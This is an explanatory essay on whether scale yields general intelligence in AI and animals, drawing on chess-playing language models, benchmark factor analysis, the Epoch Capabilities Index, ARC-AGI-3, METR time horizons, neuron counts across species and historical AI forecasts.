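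Epoch AI reduces the risk of memorisation in its chess puzzles by creating unusual positions. It plays the first six moves at random and lets Stockfish continue at various strengths. It then keeps positions with a single best move, except those where that move is an obvious capture. A model may still recognise familiar patterns, but it is unlikely to have seen the positions themselves.

### Queen, a language model joined to a chess network

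The strongest player in the October 2026 tests was Queen, a model that Bhaskar and colleagues built at Princeton. It combines SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters, and a Leela network with 240 million parameters. Extra attention layers, placed before about every second layer of SmolLM3, let it use the Leela network's numbers for each square as it writes.

The researchers first trained only the connection between the two networks, along with new tokens for the squares and pieces. They generated questions automatically, starting with which piece stands on a square and which moves are legal, and progressing to the position after a sequence of up to eight moves. They then trained the combined model on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought it to a rating of 1782.

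The model then went through seven rounds of improvement that resembled AlphaZero's training but used text. In each round, the model explained a position, suggested three promising moves, and explained the positions they led to. Another language model combined these explanations into a better explanation of the original position. Stockfish filtered out results that made the analysis worse, and sometimes supplied a good move when the model had found none. Training on the remaining explanations let the model reach similar conclusions without looking ahead in separate steps. Over the seven rounds, its rating rose to 2697, with one temporary fall. The median grandmaster's rating is 2730. The Leela network plays even better on its own.

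To measure how much Queen depended on Leela, the researchers replaced the network with a written list of the pieces and their squares. They did this after the first stage of training on explanations but before the seven rounds, so nobody knows how much those rounds would have improved the model without Leela. Its rating fell from 1782 to 514, the value they give to a model that loses every game, so its true strength could be lower. Keeping Leela but leaving out the questions about the board gave the same result, so the language model also had to learn how to use the network's information.

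Queen doesn't simply repeat Leela's choices. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal quality, it disagreed with Leela's preferred move 54% of the time, though some of that disagreement could be noise because the difference between the moves was small. Queen is not an example of chess skill arising from general training, because much of its skill came from a network trained only on chess and from Stockfish's corrections. The explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol were also unnecessary. A version that started from explanations built from fixed templates and engine analysis was stronger after three rounds, at 2497 compared with 2346.

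Queen's explanations were weaker than its moves. On a scale from 1 to 5 for the correct use of chess ideas, Queen scored 2.76 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61, although Queen's playing rating was more than 600 points higher. Sol judged the explanations and may have favoured its own style. Bhaskar and colleagues still accept that the problem is real, because their method can improve the model's analysis of moves but can't teach it to describe ideas it has never seen explained.

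## Observed breadth of skill across many tasks

A language model that played chess like a grandmaster could still be poor at law or medicine. To find out whether skills go together, researchers give many models many tests and check whether the models that do well on one also do well on the others. They mostly do, but only some of the possible explanations support the scaling hypothesis.

### One factor or several

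The usual method is factor analysis, which psychologists developed after Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Here is an example with invented scores.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Law | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 |

Maths, coding and law put the models in the same order, and the correlation between any two of them is above 0.95. Poker has almost no correlation with any of the three. Factor analysis treats each score as

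score = test average + loading × g + remainder

where g is one hidden number for each model, the loading is how strongly a test depends on g, and the remainder is whatever g leaves unexplained. A computer looks for the values of g and the loadings that make the remainders as small as possible. If the analyst first puts the four tests on the same scale, a single factor accounts for about 74% of the variation in this table, and almost all the rest is poker. Without the poker column, the factor would account for 99%.

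Early studies of real models found a large general factor, sometimes alongside other factors. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and identified three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Also that year, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto reported that one component explained about 80% of the variation across standard benchmarks and three explained about 97%. Within a family of similar models, these components rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation.

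Those studies mostly predate models that reason before answering. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) included newer models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a single number and checked how well it predicted the model's scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. They didn't set out to test whether one number is enough, and they write that it "of course" isn't. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

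### Why scores might rise together

A general factor shows that scores rise together, which can happen even when skill in one subject doesn't help with another. If a company sold a bundle of three separate programs, one each for maths, coding and law, and doubled the training of all three every year, scores for the yearly bundles would correlate almost perfectly, even though nothing learned in one subject was used in another. Language models share parameters between subjects, and the experiments with cellular automata showed that some transfer happens. But developers also add text and practice problems for every popular subject at once, so part of the factor probably comes from shared growth in training data.

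Computation has a similar effect. A study of children aged four to sixteen would find that vocabulary, height and running speed are correlated, because all three increase with age. A study that mixes small models from 2023 with huge ones from 2025 will find a strong general factor, but much of it may reflect differences in size and date. Comparing models from about the same time removes some of this effect. Among ten such models in the Game Arena matches, rankings in chess barely predicted rankings in poker.

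The choice of tests matters too, as the poker column shows. Most benchmarks consist of typed questions or programming tasks whose answers software can check. A factor drawn from them describes that kind of work and could look quite different if half the tests involved teaching a class or running a small business.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI now publishes the single number from Ho and colleagues' method as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks as its ingredients, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on each:

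expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise near that difficulty. The equation is nearly the Elo formula, with the benchmark in place of the opponent, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

The same gain in general capability can look like steady progress on one test and a breakthrough on another, depending on the slope α. WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) and the original ARC-AGI puzzles have the same estimated difficulty, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

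A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, because other models took both sets. As with Elo, only differences between scores have meaning, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it took first place with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Lee also gives scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, meaning it did as well on the mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall score of 170. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

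These gaps are small. Epoch AI gives 90% ranges about six points wide for the leading models of mid-2026, so a two-point lead could easily be noise. The best scores have risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the six points between Astra's mathematics and software scores equal about five months of progress. Astra's skills are a little uneven, but far less so than those of Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

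The index has limits, however. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make their models look more capable than they are. An average can also hide a decline in one skill. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, rated Astra about 90 Elo points above GPT-5.6 Sol on long office tasks, yet Astra presented its results less well than the older model. A high index score doesn't guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six newer models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that by then topped the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

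### Games without instructions

If a model's breadth came only from practice on every subject, the model should struggle with tasks nobody had prepared it for. The ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, are the best-known attempt to check this. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the second version, which consisted of abstract puzzles.

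ARC-AGI-3 uses small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then reach the goal. About 500 members of the public played the games to set a human baseline, and people can solve all of them. In May 2026 the best models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

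A few months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another on the same set of games, which the organisers keep off the public internet. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the setups differ in what information the model retains. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, Astra retains only the notes it writes. In the other, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

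| Reasoning effort | Notes only | With OpenAI's memory software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The lower number is fairer for comparing companies, and it partly measures how well a model selects what to write down. The higher number describes Astra together with OpenAI's memory software, and may be the better comparison with people, who could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so most of its failures in the standard setup seem to have come from losing what it had already worked out. A higher effort setting usually helped a lot when Astra had only its notes, but with its memory preserved, it did nearly as well with no reasoning effort as with the maximum.

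Astra also learned quickly. With the memory software and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected learning speed to keep distinguishing people from AI, because a model might need far more trial and error to solve a game.

This result is hard to reconcile with Chollet's 2019 comparison of neural networks to lookup tables. But counting actions inside a game leaves out the model's earlier practice, which Chollet's definition includes. A developer could also train a model on thousands of invented games of the same type. The test games would be new, but the kind of task would be familiar, much as new chess puzzles were for KinGPT. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as generally intelligent, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test.

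A third setup let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules of combat, then a model of how the patrols move, and another program to check its predictions against the screen. For each game, Astra built the kind of components that programmers had to supply for alpha-beta chess engines.

### General models against specialists

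Researchers used to rely on specialised models to design proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and drug researchers often want one that sticks to a particular target, such as a molecule on the surface of a virus. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general models could design such proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. UA.News, summarising a report in *Nature*, put the success rate at about 11% of designs.

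Specialised models helped to supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the 11% isn't due to the general model alone. In 2023, Joseph Watson and colleagues reported a success rate of 19% for RFdiffusion, a network built for protein design, although with different targets and tests. The OpenAI result is good evidence that a general model can take on a specialist's job and use the specialist's tools, but not that it does the job better.

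StarCraft allows a cleaner comparison. Hobbyists have long written programs to play this strategy game, in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), nine language models each had one hour to write such a program in C++. They started from a skeleton program that could only mine, and they could play practice games against existing programs. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs, but these won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written ones. This one-hour result doesn't show what Astra could write in a month. The models that practised most against strong opponents generally did best, even though they lost those games at first.

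StarSkirmish results also correlated only weakly (0.26) with Artificial Analysis's general index, which combines many popular tests and on which Astra tied for fourth place among these models. The correlation was stronger with WeirdML and with a set of olympiad programming problems. McPheeters suggests that developers now tune their models for the most popular tests, so scores on those tests no longer track performance on difficult coding in general. If so, that is also a reason to distrust a general factor computed from popular tests. With nine models, though, a measured correlation of 0.26 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8.

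The setup also affects these results. In McPheeters' earlier *StarSkirmish Bench* (2026), all models used the same neutral software at a lower reasoning setting, and Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 nearly tied. Astra clearly led when each model ran at its highest setting in its own company's software.

Language models do worse when they have to play StarCraft themselves. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow ran 171 matches between models and found that none of the models played above beginner level. Astra won 16 of 18 games against the other models at medium effort, its second-lowest listed setting, and all 18 at extra-high effort, but it was still a beginner by human standards. Older models treated the game as if it were turn-based, and their opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. Run-time computation has a disadvantage here that it doesn't have in a written exam, because the game continues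 while the model thinks. By contrast, DeepMind's AlphaStar, a network trained only for the sequel, StarCraft II, reached grandmaster level in 2019.

### Longer tasks and open problems

The research organisation METR measures breadth differently, by the length of the tasks a model can finish. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

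A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a person for 27 hours of any job, because the tasks are mostly software and a tool that fails half the time needs supervision. But the skills involved overlap with those in other tests. Ho and colleagues found that their single number explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon across the models they could compare. Some of that agreement must come from newer models being better at everything, for the reasons already discussed.

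The most striking evidence of how far these skills extend comes from mathematics. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Practice on similar problems may have contributed to that score, but a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found before. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which can be found by luck, made up about a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human ones.

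Run-time computation clearly contributed. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is about a hundred years of work for a single agent. In mathematics, proof-checking software can pick out the successful attempts.

The same software makes mathematics easy to train on. A developer can give a model millions of problems and reward every correct solution, and can do much the same in programming by running the code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in both fields to this kind of training. Such training is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where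 success is vaguely defined or takes years to confirm.

If targeted training explains much of the progress, models should be weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, and METR found some evidence of that. It asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the gains there are smaller or come later.

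Targeted training and scale overlap, because practice with rewards also uses enormous amounts of computation. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to combined work on pre-training (the prediction stage), reinforcement learning and alignment, and hasn't published how much each contributed. Targeted training explains well why mathematics and programming are ahead of other subjects. It explains less well the success on ARC-AGI-3, where the rules of each game were new, and in protein design, where the answer came from a laboratory weeks after the model had finished. Those successes are better evidence that skill spreads across tasks, although the ARC-AGI-3 result depended on memory software and the protein design result on specialised models.

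## Evidence from the brains of humans and other animals

Humans are the clearest case of skill that spreads across tasks, and they have the largest brains of any primate. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that human skills spread this way because evolution increased the amount of information the whole brain can store and pass between its systems in a given time. Many rival theories attribute human intelligence to one new mental faculty, such as grammar, understanding other minds or reasoning about causes. But a faculty for grammar doesn't explain tools or mathematics, and a faculty for understanding other minds doesn't explain grammar. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, enlarging a capacity that apes already had was enough to produce general intelligence.

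### How one more item can make a difference in kind

Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that an animal that can hold fewer than four items in mind can't recognise the pattern ABAB, however clever it is otherwise. Two copies of the pair AB take up four places, and seeing only three items, ABA, doesn't reveal that the pair is repeating. Such an animal could still learn from long practice that B follows A and A follows B, and so predict every symbol. But this wouldn't help it with CDCD, whereas an animal that had grasped the rule could apply it at once.

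Recognizing ABAB doesn't strictly require holding four items in memory, because an animal that can hold only three could notice that each item matches the one two places earlier. Telling ABBA from ABBC is a stricter test. Viewing either sequence three items at a time, the animal would see a change followed by a repeat (ABB), then a repeat followed by a change (BBA or BBC). Only an animal that holds all four items can tell that the last matches the first in ABBA but not in ABBC.

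Cantlon and Piantadosi also compared sequences of different lengths with the shortest programs that generate them. For very short sequences, no program was shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner could only memorise them. Programs shorter than the sequence began to appear once the learner could hold more than four or five items. The exact threshold depends on which operations the programs can use, but some threshold is unavoidable.

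They also point to language models, where some abilities appear only at large sizes, and to chess, where general methods with more computing power beat hand-built knowledge. But chess engines also needed decades of redesign.

### Differences on the simplest tasks

If capacity is the explanation, humans should do better even on tasks that need no grammar or understanding of other minds. Cantlon and Piantadosi collected results from many earlier experiments:

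| Task | Other primates | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Find the odd one out of three objects, 90% correct | Monkeys: 3,508 trials; chimpanzees: 2,208 | Ages 3 to 5: 203 trials; age 6: 96 |
| Tell sequences apart, 90% correct | Macaques: 400 trials | 30 trials |
| Repeat a series of locations, above chance | Baboons: up to 4 items | Up to 6 items |
| Remember pictures | Baboons: 3,500 to 5,000 in three to five years | Over 2,500 in about five hours |

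These gaps confound tests of supposedly special abilities. In one experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned by watching how to open puzzle boxes that took one or two steps, but only children aged three and four copied a three-step solution. A researcher who tested only the hardest box might conclude that apes can't imitate. In another study, a child and a bonobo had similar experience of language from the age of three months. The bonobo understood word order, since it could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water". But it had trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which requires the listener to keep more in mind.

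But such comparisons are rarely fair. Human participants can name the pictures to themselves, and they know what a test is. Practice can also narrow the gap. After a year of training to recall the positions of briefly flashed numerals, chimpanzees performed within the human range with five numerals, though with six they scored 65% to the humans' 80%. A bigger problem, as Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge, is that nobody has a direct measure of general capacity. Researchers who infer an animal's capacity from its failures can't then use that capacity to explain the failures.

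Child development is their other main source of evidence. According to one scale they cite, children can relate two things at age two, three things at age five and four things at age eleven. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" relates four things. At around five, children start to pass the false-belief test, which requires them to predict that someone will look for an object where that person wrongly thinks it is. Between the ages of three and five, skill at relational tasks that don't involve minds accounts for 80% of the age-related variation in false-belief scores.

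That fits the theory, but many abilities improve between three and five, so the correlation doesn't show that capacity causes the other improvements. The ages don't match well either. Cantlon and Piantadosi place the leap to four-item rules between three and five, whereas on the scale it comes at eleven.

### Counting neurons

Elephants and whales have larger brains than humans, which seems to refute the simple theory that larger brains make animals more intelligent. The neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent developed a way to count a brain's neurons rather than measure its size. They dissolve brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope, and use a stain to find what share came from neurons.

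Neuron counts showed that brain weight scales differently in different groups of mammals. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy, because the neurons also get larger. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only 11 times as heavy. A rodent would need a 35-kilogram brain to have as many neurons as a human.

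Herculano-Houzel used the primate rule to predict that a 1.5-kilogram brain would contain 93 billion neurons. The average count in human brains was 86 billion, so she calls the human brain "a linearly scaled-up primate brain". The rule was much less accurate for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part that handles much of perception, planning and language. It predicts 25 billion neurons there, but the count was 16 billion.

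| Animal | Brain mass | All neurons | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Gorilla | About 500 g | 33 billion (estimate) | About 8 billion |
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,700 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| African elephant | About 4,500 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

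The gorilla's total comes from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, and the elephant's comes from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014). The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Humans' superior abilities therefore fit the neuron counts only if neurons in the cortex matter most. That is plausible, but it means a brain's abilities depend on where its neurons are as well as how many it has.

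The whale figures are also in dispute. Earlier researchers extrapolated from thin slices of tissue and estimated that the minke whale's cortex has about 13 billion neurons and the pilot whale's over 37 billion, more than twice the human figure. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) put the minke whale's figure at only 3.2 billion and blame the older method for the difference, though they examined half of one whale's brain and doubled the result. If the older pilot whale figure were right, having many cortical neurons clearly wouldn't be enough for human-like intelligence.

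Even the number of neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the usual figure of around 86 billion comes from the brains of four men, a sample consistent with an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later count of five elderly women's brains averaged 67 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure. On any of these estimates, humans have roughly two to three times as many neurons as gorillas.

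### Do bigger brains solve more problems?

Among non-human primates, absolute brain size predicts performance on cognitive tests better than brain size relative to body size, according to a 2007 analysis by Robert Deaner and colleagues that Herculano-Houzel cites. Capuchins have larger brains for their bodies than gorillas do, but gorillas perform better on the tests.

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues gave 36 species two tests of self-control. In one, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The tube was then replaced with a transparent one, and the animal had to use the open end again instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall. Species with larger brains generally did better. But ravens, whose brains weigh about 14 grams, later matched chimpanzees on the tube test. This is less surprising given their neuron count than their brain size, because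 a raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in the region that corresponds to the cortex, roughly as many as a capuchin monkey.

In carnivores, brain size relative to body size was a better measure. Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016) gave locked boxes of food to 39 species in zoos, and those with large brains for their body size were more likely to open them. These studies support a link between brain size and problem-solving, but the best measure of brain size depends on the animals and the task.

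### Relations between relations

Darwin thought that human and animal minds differ in degree, not in kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that only humans can reason systematically about relations, rather than about how things look. In a standard test, an animal sees a pair of identical shapes, AA, and must choose between BB and CD. BB is correct because its shapes are also identical, although neither looks like A.

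Most animals find this very hard. In 2001, two baboons learned a version with 16 pictures in each display but did much worse when the displays had only a few pictures. This suggests they had been responding to how varied a display looked. Tool use shows a similar limit. Rooks and chimpanzees that had learned to get food out of a tube without dropping it into a trap could do the same with tubes that looked similar, but not with tubes that worked the same way and looked different. Children generalise much better from the age of four or five.

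Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that some animals do pass. Crows have matched pairs by relation, and so have chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different". In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) suggests that other animals might show more relational thought if they first had the right experience. The matching results rule out the strict claim that no animal can compare relations, but passing one matching test falls far short of human reasoning.

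The size of the gap between humans and other animals can't settle the dispute, because a capacity threshold could also produce a sharp break. The gap may also look sharper than it was. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) notes that all our closest relatives, who might have filled it, are extinct. A better test is whether animals do gradually worse as a task involves more items, or fail at relations even when there is little to remember. The task of matching AA to BB seems to favour Penn and colleagues, because all the pictures can stay in view. Cantlon and Piantadosi would answer that the animal still has to relate four things at once.

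### Is language the missing faculty?

Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky trace language to a single new operation, which joins two units into a larger unit that can be joined to others. For example, "ate" combines with "marshmallows", and the result combines with "Wendy". Nobody has seen animals combine calls into an open-ended range of new meanings, which supports this kind of account. But memory also limits people, and few can follow "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", although the sentence only applies a familiar rule twice.

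Anna Jon-And and Johan Lind take a position between the two. According to Stockholm University's *The difference between human and animal language*, they attribute language to a uniquely human memory for the exact order of events. They have also argued that animals, lacking this memory, can't simulate events in their heads. Jacobs, Persson and Gärdenfors (2025), in *Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck*, reply that there is overwhelming evidence that mammals and birds do this.

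Language also lets a brain handle more. The word "aunt" combines several family relations into one item, which leaves room for others. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues studied the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers. The Pirahã could match a row of objects one for one while it was in view, but made mistakes when they had to remember how many there were. Their brains are like anyone else's, so number words must supply an ability that brain size alone doesn't.

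### Knowledge stored outside the brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success mainly to knowledge that accumulates over generations. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cultural accounts of this kind often start from differences of degree between individual minds. In these accounts, those differences make culture possible, and culture then produces the differences in kind.

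Henrich's examples include the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861, in an area where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, apparently without the preparation that makes it safe. They had large brains and a strong motive to solve the problem, but lacked the necessary knowledge.

A 2007 experiment supports the same conclusion. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave one set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantities and causes, but the children scored about twice as high on social tasks, such as learning by watching. A general advantage in capacity should have raised the children's scores on both kinds of task.

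Cantlon and Piantadosi answer that learning from others is itself demanding, because the learner can't set the pace, and that even apes raised by people in a rich social environment, such as the bonobo that grew up with language, don't reach a human child's level. They add that apes can do most of what children under about three can do, so a test at two and a half may come too early to reveal the difference.

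The two explanations can also work together. If each generation retains 90% of a body of knowledge, only 12% is left after twenty generations, compared with 82% if each retains 99%. A modest improvement in learning could therefore determine whether knowledge builds up or disappears.

The history of human culture fits quite well with the version of the scaling hypothesis in which progress comes from more data. Human brains reached roughly their present size well over 100,000 years ago, while writing and nearly all of mathematics are only a few thousand years old. The later progress came from giving much the same brain more information, as a lab might train an existing network on more text. But number words, writing and schools also changed how people learn and calculate, so they were partly better methods, not just more data.

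### Why evolution didn't run a controlled test

Comparing species shows that general intelligence can arise in a brain made of ordinary primate parts, but it can't show that enlarging the brain was sufficient, because other things changed too. *Human brain evolution writ large and small* (2012) acknowledges that the by-products of a larger brain are difficult to separate from specialised changes for language or for understanding other minds.

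Larger brains are wired differently, even if natural selection doesn't target wiring. According to *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), the number of cortical neurons with long-distance connections in primates is proportional to N^0.841, where N is the total number of cortical neurons. Doubling the total therefore cuts the share with such connections by about 10%. Some regions may also have grown more than others. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old measurements that put the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, at nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. But Herculano-Houzel says modern measurements have overturned the idea that this region is unusually large in humans. Childhood also grew longer, so a human brain has more time to learn and more people to learn from.

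The size of the increase in neurons is another reason to doubt that it explains human intelligence by itself. Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as gorillas, while AI companies have enlarged language models more than a hundredfold. Neurons and parameters aren't equivalent, but a doubling is small by the standards of machine learning. Either brains gain far more from extra size than artificial networks do, or much of the human advantage came from something else.

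Comparing people with one another keeps the species the same and culture roughly similar. A 2015 analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence-test scores, so volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. Cantlon and Piantadosi say their theory isn't about differences within a species. This result therefore doesn't count against the theory, but it also means the theory can't be tested with one of the few comparisons that hold the brain's basic design fixed.

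Breeding experiments come closer to changing size alone. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported breeding guppies for large or small brains. After two generations the brains differed in size by about 9%, and the large-brained females were better at learning to tell two symbols from four. But selection may have changed more than brain size, and the females did better at one simple task, which doesn't show a new kind of thinking.

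## The record of forecasts that rested on scale

Since the 1950s, people have been predicting what faster machines and bigger networks would do, and we can now check many of those predictions. A forecaster has to commit before seeing the result, so a correct forecast is better evidence than an explanation made up afterwards. The famous forecasts aren't a fair sample, though, because people mostly remember the ones that turned out strikingly right or wrong.

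### Chess as the core of human intellect

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. A year later Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. They reasoned that chess has far too many continuations for a computer to search them all, so a good program would have to pick out a few promising moves, as people do. They expected that whatever let it choose well, rather than its raw speed, would also help with other hard problems.

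The machine champion arrived in 1997, thirty years late. Simon admitted in *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report in The Spokesman-Review from February 1996, that he hadn't understood that brute force, rather than selectivity, would bring computers level with people. After the 1997 match, he gave brute force less credit. In their half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he and Toshinori Munakata pointed out that the machine had only doubled in speed since 1996. With pruning, each extra half-move multiplied its work by four or five, so doubling its speed let it search about half of one half-move deeper. Yet grandmasters had seen a marked change in its play, which Simon and Munakata attributed mainly to added chess knowledge. Whether speed or knowledge mattered more, Deep Blue's skill didn't extend beyond chess, so the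 1958 forecast failed on its main point.

Simon and Munakata made a better forecast in the same article. They expected pattern recognition to gradually replace brute-force search. They thought programmers couldn't write all the patterns by hand, so machines should learn them from published games and from their own analysis. AlphaZero learned from its own analysis twenty years later. But search hasn't been replaced, because it still adds hundreds of rating points to a trained network.

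Experts also misjudged how quickly computers would simply get better at chess, and they erred in both directions. Simon's forecast was thirty years too early. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) recalls telling an AI class in 1996 that computers would need many years to challenge the best humans, but they did so within a year.

### Hofstadter's program that preferred poetry

In the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Hofstadter knew of research suggesting that masters see a position in meaningful groups of pieces and don't look much further ahead than weaker players. Great chess therefore seemed to need the same flexible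 perception as everything else people do.

Davis called Hofstadter's guess thoroughly disproved in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Kasparov's 1996 match against Deep Blue. Deep Blue could find brilliant moves but couldn't answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to work out the machine's weaknesses. Davis allowed that this ability might stop being enough to win at chess, and a year later it was no longer enough. It is still essential in most other kinds of work.

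Superhuman chess didn't require general ability. Current language models are nearly the opposite of what Hofstadter pictured, because they have a good deal of general ability without superhuman chess. Any leading model can explain the rules of chess and discuss poetry, but the best of them would still lose most games against a grandmaster.

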